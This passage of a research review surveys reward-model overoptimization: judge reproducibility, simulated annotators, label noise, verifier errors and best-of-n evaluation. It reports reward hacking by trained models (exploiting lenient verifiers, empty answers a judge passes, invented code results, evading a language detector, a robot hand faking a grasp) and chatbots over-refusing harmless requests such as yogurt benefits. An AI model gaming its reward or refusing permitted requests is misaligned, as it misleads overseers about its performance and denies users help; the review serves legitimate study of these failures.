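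Running the judge twice doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores both times, so its repeat coefficient was 1.000 regardless of its accuracy. Zhu recommends comparing the verdicts with known correct ones or, if there are none, rewording the instructions. Rewording can change the results. Sunkavalli's judges kept nearly the same order of severity under a reworded Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not under a reworded English one (0.56). Three wordings are too few for a reliable estimate, though. In Zhu's simulated studies with three wordings, a judge that was perfectly consistent under any one wording had an average coefficient of 0.865, but individual studies commonly gave values from 0.67 to 0.99.

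### Mistakes that a scorer repeats

Low reproducibility caps validity at √ρ, but a highly reproducible score can still have low validity. For example, a program that checks only an answer's format always gives the same answer the same score, so its reliability is 1. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used such a program as the reward for a small model solving school mathematics problems. The model learned to use the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy improved only a third as much as when the reward depended on correct answers.

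Setting a judge's temperature to zero can make its scores more reproducible but less suitable for training. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses words, and in Sunkavalli's study it produced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the judge. Reinforcement learning averages out errors that change from run to run, but a temperature of zero can make them permanent. A judge that used to give an answer 600 points in 60% of runs and 640 in the rest, an average of 616, might then give it 600 every time.

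Whether a judge repeatedly errs towards approval or rejection also matters. Zhu's judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the model learned to exploit verifiers that erred towards approval, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The experiments covered a narrow task and one model with 4 billion parameters, but the result fits the arithmetic of pass-or-fail verifiers, where wrongly passed answers cause most of the harm.

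*MetaRubric* (2026) observed a similar failure during training. The judge that supplied the reward sometimes gave high marks for required information that the answer didn't contain. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. The stronger judges counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed, but this stricter rule alone can't explain the fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down and can't make one curve fall while another rises. A judge's errors can do that only if they favor some answers over others, so that training can produce more of the favored kind.

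The data that Bai and colleagues collected contain a mistake of this kind. When their crowdworkers tested the chatbot with harmful requests, they picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a good reply looked like. Some of the resulting chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that a harmlessness reward model based on the same dataset rewarded chatbots for refusing to describe the health benefits of yogurt, while a reward model not used in training penalized the same refusals. Splitting the original data in half would probably not have exposed this error, because crowdworkers labeled both halves under the same instructions.

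## Experiments with simulated annotators

Researchers have to measure quality at many levels of optimization to find where true quality peaks, and human judges are usually too expensive for that. Many experiments therefore use a simulated annotator, which is a large, fixed reward model whose score counts as true quality. This gold reward model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimize against the proxy and track both models' scores as they optimize further.

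The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture fully. Researchers can also control rater noise in a simulation, by making the annotator perfectly consistent or flipping any share of its labels, to test whether unreliable labels cause overoptimization.

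### Perfectly consistent labels

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, all small by current standards. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, 10,000 of which they kept for testing. It always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as better, so labeling a pair again would have given the same result, and the annotator had a reliability of 1 in the terms of testing theory.

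The gold reward still rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so overoptimization does not require noisy raters. Because the labels were consistent, the proxies' errors came from what they had failed to learn.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward measured from its starting level, the curves are

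best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how fast further optimization reduces it. If the reward model's only error were normally distributed and independent of quality, β would be zero for best-of-n and the gold reward would keep rising roughly in proportion to d. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. This is four times the KL divergence, so a curve that peaks at 2 nats loses its gain by 8. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

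"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

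Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the same amount of optimization did less harm. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that can't tell answers apart has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and going through them four times lowered it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

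Two other changes made less difference. A larger chatbot started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose that among the original chatbot's answers, longer ones are always better. The proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to account for most of β. They link α to the ordinary shortfall from selecting on a noisy score. This is an interpretation of the curves, and other kinds of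 error that depend on quality could produce a similar decline.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the chatbot directly on preference pairs. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and many runs with a loose KL limit did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning curve and a quadratic in d both fitted these win rates well, and about equally, so the results don't favor either formula. Because the training preferences came from people, this experiment can't separate the effect of rater noise from that of other errors.

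### Flipped labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that label noise strongly affected whether further optimization made a model worse. They simulated annotators by prompting language models and trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 comparisons. Their main simulation used 13 different annotators and also flipped 25% of the labels at random. Optimizing against the resulting reward model first raised and then lowered the win rate, as it did when the labels came from people. When all the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, with no flips, the win rate didn't fall.

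They then tested the two sources of noise separately. Under best-of-n, quality did not decline with either the pool of 13 annotators without flipped labels or the single GPT-4 annotator. Adding random flips produced most of the overoptimization. To choose a flip rate, they tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest at which quality declined.

The next table adds two calculations to this result. The first is how often two annotators with that flip rate would agree if they were otherwise identical. The second applies the earlier rule that N labels, with a share p of them flipped, carry about as much information as (1 − 2p)²N clean labels.

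| Labels flipped | Two annotators would agree | Clean labels with similar information | Win rate declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | 71% | 4,200 | No |
| 25% | 63% | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | 55% | 900 | Yes |

The simulation showed no decline at 71% agreement, which is typical of human raters, but human labels did lead to a decline in the same project. This may be partly because the project's crowdworkers were less consistent than most. A single crowdworker differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the simulated pool without flips and 43% for the pool with them. People's errors may also depend on features such as length, a pattern that random flips can't reproduce.

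In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy when 30% of the labels were wrong, across four datasets and four base models. This seems to contradict the AlpacaFarm result, but the percentages overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing also gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of that means an accuracy of 55%, while guessing would keep 71%. Keeping 95% means an accuracy of 66% or 67%, a loss of about a sixth of the model's lead over chance.

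The researchers also evaluated the reward models only on ordinary pairs, which is a weak test of how they rank the very high-scoring answers that best-of-n selects. In one dataset, noise even improved the models' calibration on these pairs, lowering the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.09.

Other label-flipping studies measured the performance of the finished chatbot. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a chatbot trained with DPO won 83% of its comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and 80% when 30% were. The starting system won 48%, so most of the gain remained at the higher noise rate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but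 by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The (1 − 2p)² rule roughly predicts this acceleration. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% cuts the information in the labels by a little less than half, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts the information by three quarters.

The conflict between Gao's and Dubois's results is therefore smaller than it looks. In both, a reward model with too little information about the gold preferences failed under optimization. Noise makes overoptimization come sooner, but removing it doesn't prevent the problem, since Gao and colleagues saw it with clean labels. Their proxies were mostly much smaller, and they optimized harder. Their best-of-n runs reached 60,000 draws, while Dubois and colleagues normally used 1,024, or about 6 nats. The clean AlpacaFarm runs might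 have declined with more optimization. A slight decline could also have gone unnoticed, because a win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

If noise acts like a loss of data, its effect on optimization depends on how much optimization a given amount of data supports. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it with a larger gold model.

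Their theory imagines a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. A developer has M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the original system. Then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K is the KL limit from earlier. The limit in M comes from counting answers. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the expected reward of any other answer is the average. The best the developer can do is find the best relevant answer in the data. On average, the data contain at most 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an average answer instead.

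Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to this limit by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair once. This gives a complete ranking, from which the developer picks the best relevant answer. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large datasets and budgets the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank answers by the share of their comparisons they win. As M grows, each answer is compared more often, so random errors average out and the loss from noise shrinks towards zero.

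More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Doubling to 600,000 adds only 0.13. The theory also suggests letting the KL budget grow with log M. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1 for large n, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many draws. A developer can't use this rule to calculate n, because p is unknown for a real dataset.

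The theory explains why the gold gain stops growing but not why it falls. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected gold gain always equals the expected proxy gain, however hard the developer optimizes. A decline requires a proxy that predicts gold reward less accurately than the ideal one would from the same comparisons, as any trained network presumably does.

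A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled answers from a small Qwen3 chatbot, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The dataset contained 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding whole prompts at a time, so larger sets contained more prompts but no more pairs per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward over the values of n they tried, up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also tested the ideal KL-penalized solution by reweighting the same answers instead of training a chatbot.

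Peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, but statistical tests favored the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels. The gold rewards weren't exactly normal, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption of normality.

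In the noisy runs, the gold model's labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the clean labels, which is more noise than human raters usually produce. By the arcsine formula, an annotator who matches the truth 66.4% of the time has a reliability of about 0.24, and two such annotators would agree on 58% of pairs. The square-root curve still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 95% to 96% for the middle one, though a curve in log M fitted the smallest slightly better.

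These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height. The fitted curve has a free intercept and slope, so it would fit just as well if noise had halved every gain. Aouad and colleagues plot the peaks for clean and noisy labels but don't report the difference between them. As a rough estimate from the theory, if errors were equally likely on all pairs, 300,000 noisy labels would carry about as much information as 32,000 clean ones, and the limit would drop from 5.2 to 4.7 standard deviations, about 9%. The actual drop may be smaller, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the wrong answer matters little.

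The same reasoning predicts the AlpacaFarm results less well. Flipping 25% of the labels leaves as much information as a quarter as many clean labels, so the best n should also drop to about a quarter. Dubois and colleagues found that an n of around 16 worked best with flipped labels, which implies a peak near 64 for clean ones. Yet with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate hadn't declined even at 1,024. The flips seem to have lowered the best n more than the loss of information alone predicts, possibly because the flipped labels were equivalent to only 2,500 clean ones, close to the threshold below which Gao's proxies learned almost nothing.

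### Noise in pass-or-fail rewards

Researchers who train against a verifier instead of a reward model can put errors directly into the reward and choose whether those errors are random or systematic.

For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses Youden's J, the share of right answers that the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If every verdict has a probability p of being flipped, J equals 1 − 2p. The theory predicts that a positive J slows learning, a J of zero stops it and a negative J reverses it. In the results that *Checking the Checkers* reports on coding problems, the kind of error mattered even when J was the same. At a J of 0.3, the trained system scored 16.0 if most of the errors were wrongly failed answers and 14.6 if most were wrongly passed ones, compared with 20.8 for an accurate verifier.

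Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems and flipped test results in several ways. In one version, they reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers to the same problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89% reached without noise, and with 30% reversed it was 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and with 20% reversed the true loss could be almost 3 points.

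Flipping the verdicts on individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best reward fell from 90% to about 86%. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. Reversing the whole group gives every answer the same reward, so the system learns nothing from it, just as it would without noise. If the verifier marks just one of the eight wrong, that answer looks much worse than the rest, and training pushes the system away from a right answer. These pushes average out over time, but they make each update less accurate. Two verifiers with the same error rate can therefore give different results if their errors cluster differently.

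Other experiments found even greater tolerance of noise. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, against 76% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. Results for Qwen models should be read with caution. In another experiment, even random rewards raised a mathematical Qwen2.5 model's score on the same benchmark by 21 points. The model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reproduce the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for more than half of the problems. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

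Systematic errors can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with an accurate verifier raised their accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The paper then introduced specific faults into the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Result of training |
| --- | --- |
| Fails or passes a random share of answers wrongly | Slower, with similar final accuracy at moderate noise |
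| Fails right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Passes answers close to the right number | Stops improving early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at 64% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly continued with correct arithmetic. Models that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by an invented result. The researchers measured this with the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a phrase really are. Common phrases led to collapse if this value was negative and to an early plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value did little harm, because the models used them less and less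 as they learned to answer correctly.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, a verifier passed any answer within a certain distance of the right number, above or below. A second verifier accepted only the half of that range on one side of the right number. It made strictly fewer mistakes on the original system's answers, but training against it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

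Even a very high error rate can do little harm if the only errors are rejections of correct answers. When the verifier failed every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. The other model, OLMo, evaded the program that detected the language.

Some errors are systematic but give the system nothing to exploit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied answer keys that contained a language model's own wrong answers. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. These errors don't average out, because the same question has the same wrong answer every time. But they don't reward one habit across all questions, so accuracy falls gradually.

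Real judges can have errors that only some training runs learn to exploit. The survey describes ten training runs on mathematics problems that used the same AI judge and differed only in their random seed. The judge's error rate was the same at the start of all ten runs, but five collapsed, mostly because the system learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed.

A developer may not be able to tell from the reward that this is happening. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a developer cannot in general detect wrongly passed answers from what they observe during such training. Detecting them requires extra information about correctness, such as an audit of some answers. The researchers in the experiments above could measure the damage only because they already had an accurate verifier.

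### What the gold reward leaves out

In a simulation, the gold reward is true quality by definition. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns the same preference has made no error. The shared error B, which remains after averaging over all raters, is therefore zero in all these experiments. Simulations can show how a reward model differs from its labels, but they can't measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

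Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. One of their examples comes from an earlier experiment with a simulated robotic hand. People judged whether the hand was grasping a ball, and it learned to only appear to grasp the ball. A simulated annotator that reproduced those judgments perfectly would have recorded the trick as a success.

Their own data contain a milder case. They asked the chatbot "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and scored its answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The highest-scoring of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a clumsy sentence about a pothole being a "structural vulnerability", with a gold reward of 0.55, though most people would probably consider it a worse answer.

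Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make mistakes similar to each other's. Their gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, which may have made the gold model's preferences easier for the proxies to learn than human preferences. The real gap between proxy score and quality could then be larger than the simulated gap.

Dubois and colleagues had people compare chatbots trained on different kinds of labels with the same older OpenAI model. The starting chatbot won 44% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55% with human labels and to 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. The noisy simulated labels had best reproduced the human pattern of overoptimization and roughly matched human raters' inconsistency and preference for long answers, but the chatbot trained on them won only 43% of its comparisons, no better than the starting chatbot.

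## Tests on fixed sets of answers

Best-of-n leaves the chatbot unchanged, so researchers can study it without training anything. They collect many answers to each prompt once and score every answer with both the reward model and a better standard, such as a program that checks whether the answer is right. They can then calculate what best-of-n would have returned for each n.

To do this, rank the K answers to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Of all the ways to draw n of them, the answer at rank j wins in a share of

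C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose four answers, in order of rising score, have a quality of 2, 6, 9 and 5. The expected quality is 5.5 with one draw, 6.5 with two, 6.0 with three and 5.0 with all four.

A set of K answers can't be used to test any n above K. With 32 answers per prompt, the test stops at 2.5 nats, and with 256 it stops at about 4.5. The results also become noisier as n approaches K, because each prompt then contributes little more than its highest-scoring answer. The test also can't show what reinforcement learning would do, since training produces answers that aren't in the set.

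### Correlation overall and within prompts

Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* applied this method to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from large Llama models. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100, and a reference score included in the data served as the better standard.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Always picking the answer with the best reference score would give the largest possible gain over a random choice. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21.0% of that gain. The judge's top-scored answer had the best reference score 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

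Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These shares imply that agreement about which prompts had better answers on average contributed about 0.41 of the correlation, and this agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

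Two further tests show that the overall correlation can mislead. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better, without changing the order of the scores. The overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the recovered share barely changed, as expected for a method that depends only on order. Landesberg also added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the four already collected for each prompt. This widened the range of quality, the reverse of range restriction, and raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered share from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

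If quality and error are normal and independent, the recovered share should equal the correlation within prompts. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts allows a check of this prediction:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Predicted recovery | Actual recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42% | 48% |
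| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 47% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 23% | 19% |

The prediction is never off by more than 6 points. It also works on a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where the correlation was 0.30 and the recovered share was 30%, even though the quality of answers that are either right or wrong isn't normally distributed.

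It fails on a sample from the benchmark RewardBench 2, where a correlation of 0.63 went with a recovered share of 87%. This can happen when, for example, each prompt has one good answer and several bad ones, because differences among the bad answers' scores lower the correlation without affecting which answer wins. It fails in the other direction for a small judge with a correlation of 0.29, which recovered only 2% when a stronger AI judge supplied the reference scores. A pilot that drew all four answers from the same chatbot gave almost identical figures, but it is weak evidence because it used only 24 prompts.

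The reference scores are imperfect, which lowers both the correlation and the recovered share. If their reliability were 0.66, the main judge's correlation with true quality would be 0.27/√0.66, or 0.33, by Spearman's attenuation formula.

### Ties and direct comparisons

The main judge recovered less than the 27% that the normal model predicts. The gap is small but probably real, since the 95% interval for the recovered share ends at 23.3%, just below 0.234, where the interval for the correlation starts. Landesberg attributes the gap mainly to ties, which affected 67% of pairs because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores.

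The correlation of 0.27 already includes some of the damage from ties, so ties explain the gap only if they hurt selection more than the correlation. That depends on whether they fall among high or low scores. A judge that gave only two scores, with 80% of answers getting the higher one, would tie two answers 68% of the time, about as often as in the real data. The best of four scores would average only 0.50 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for normally distributed scores, because nearly every prompt would have several answers tied at the top. With a correlation of 0.27 and normally distributed quality, this judge would recover 13%. If only 20% of answers got the higher score, the tie rate would be the same, but the judge would recover 26%.

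The real judge's ties were mostly of the harmful kind. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the judge could rule out weak answers but almost never identified a single best one. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

In one test, asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than having it score them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the recovered share rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs had tied under separate scoring even though their reference scores differed. GPT-5 nearly always chose between the answers in these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Perhaps seeing both answers at once reveals differences that scoring each one repeatedly can't.

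The advantage of direct comparison disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% with comparisons and 26% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 69% with comparisons and 80% with separate scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5 recovered only 21% with separate scores on the full dataset, so the 40 prompts can't be typical. Direct comparison looks promising for choosing between two answers but is unproven for choosing among more.

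### Where more draws made the answers worse

Four answers per prompt are too few to show quality rising and then falling. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in larger public sets. For each of five tasks (mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions), the sets had about 500 prompts with 32 answers each. Four chatbots wrote the answers, and programs had checked whether the answers were correct. Thirteen reward models scored them, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

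For each combination, the researchers compared the average correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four were less correct on average in only six combinations, all in programming.

| Reward model, on programming | Right answer outscores wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
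| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a fall too large to be chance. The four models with a best n of 1 ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so choosing the higher-scored of two programs already gave worse results than drawing one, as the rule of Yano and colleagues predicts. These four models failed on ordinary accuracy, which a developer could have found without studying extreme scores.

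The wrong programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or tests. These reward models' errors therefore seem to depend on features of the answer, whereas the simplest theory assumes independent errors.

The same reward model could also be safe with one chatbot and harmful with another, so the risk, like reliability, depends on both the reward model and the answers it scores. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were right 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. All six failing reward models showed this kind of reversal between chatbots.

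To test whether a developer could predict such failures, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination in half. They looked for cases where a limit on n chosen from one half clearly improved accuracy on the other. This happened in 9 of 130 tests, eight in programming and one in graduate-level science. The correctness of the top four answers in the first half predicted these cases with an area under the curve of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen problem case looked riskier than a randomly chosen safe one 98.3% of the time.

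Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be chance. In these data, the reward models with bad top scores also had low accuracy, although in theory the two measures can disagree completely. The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can measure without knowing which answers are right, was not a useful predictor (0.355, where guessing gives 0.5), which is consistent with the theory.

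Declines may be more common than these results suggest, since 32 draws is mild optimization and some declines in the simulations began only after that. Gui and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 256 answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer; accuracy peaked at 4 draws and fell 6 points by 256. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format may have caused it rather than the missing question.

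### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

Most developers choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Under the normal model, accuracy should determine the result of optimization. A scorer's correlation with true quality is √ρ, so the arcsine formula gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π, and so ρ = sin²(π · (accuracy − 1/2))

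An accuracy of 70% implies that 35% of the proxy gain is real, 80% implies 65%, and 90% implies 90%.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this relationship experimentally. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair they estimated policy regret, the loss from optimizing the proxy instead of the gold model. They did this by comparing the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model.

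Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These correlations are fairly high, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The gold reward hardly fell for any proxy with one gold model, as the normal model predicts, but fell for nearly all of them with another. The 90 pairs are also less varied than 90 unrelated pairs would be, because the ten models differ only in their flipped labels.

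The best test pairs depended on how hard the developer would optimize. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative on pairs that matched a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, which ran without a KL penalty, pairs that matched a very good answer with a middling one were better. This fits the theory that the harder a developer optimizes, the more the result depends on how well the reward model ranks the best answers.

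The choice of test pairs mattered far more in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), by Kim, Kang and colleagues. They tested 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using best-of-n with up to 1,024 draws, and measured how far the proxy's curve departed from the curve of actual accuracy. They compared this "degree of overoptimization" with scores on 16 kinds of benchmark. The table gives r², the squared correlation, for two chatbots.

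| Test answers | r², mathematics chatbot | r², general chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human solution against one wrong answer from an early GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Right and wrong answers by GPT-4o, each in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o's version of the human solution against one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three right answers against three wrong ones, all from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

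The RewardBench pairs did badly partly because a scorer could tell the answers apart by length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of GPT-4o's versions, while the early GPT-4's answers tended to be long-winded. In the bottom row, a reward model got credit only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one, which is closer to what best-of-n requires.

The name "degree of overoptimization" is misleading, because the measure can be large even when quality never falls. It is the area between the proxy and true curves divided by the area under the true curve. In the normal model, the true gain is always ρ times the proxy gain, so the measure equals 1/ρ − 1 if both use the same units. With ρ at 0.66, the measure is 0.52, even though true quality keeps rising with more draws. The high r² values therefore show that a good benchmark can predict how much of the proxy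 gain is real, but not that it can predict a decline in quality.

The degree of overoptimization correlated with results after PPO, with an r² above 0.7, but the benchmarks that matched it most closely were not the best predictors of those results. One benchmark had an r² of about 0.9 for the degree of overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO results, while the best benchmark for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that a steady training signal matters more for PPO than a perfect ranking. However, the PPO tests used at most ten reward models, so differences of this size are uncertain.

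*RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics. But for RM-Bench's design, Kim and colleagues found only a weak relationship in mathematics and a negative one in safety. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict best-of-n performance.

### A metric for the highest-scoring answers

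Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, proposed measuring the quality of the highest-scoring answers directly. Their metric, RETA, is the average quality of the fraction η of answers with the highest proxy scores, divided by the average quality of all answers. A value of 1 means that selecting answers by proxy score is no better than selecting them at random. They call this reliability, but in testing theory it is closer to validity.

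One test used 256 answers from a Llama 2 chatbot to each of 100 prompts. GPT-4 rated each answer ten times. The ratings cost about $200, and anyone can reuse them to test another reward model. For the top quarter of answers, the best reward model, Starling-7B, scored 1.063. A perfect scorer would have reached 1.184, so Starling-7B achieved 34% of the possible gain.

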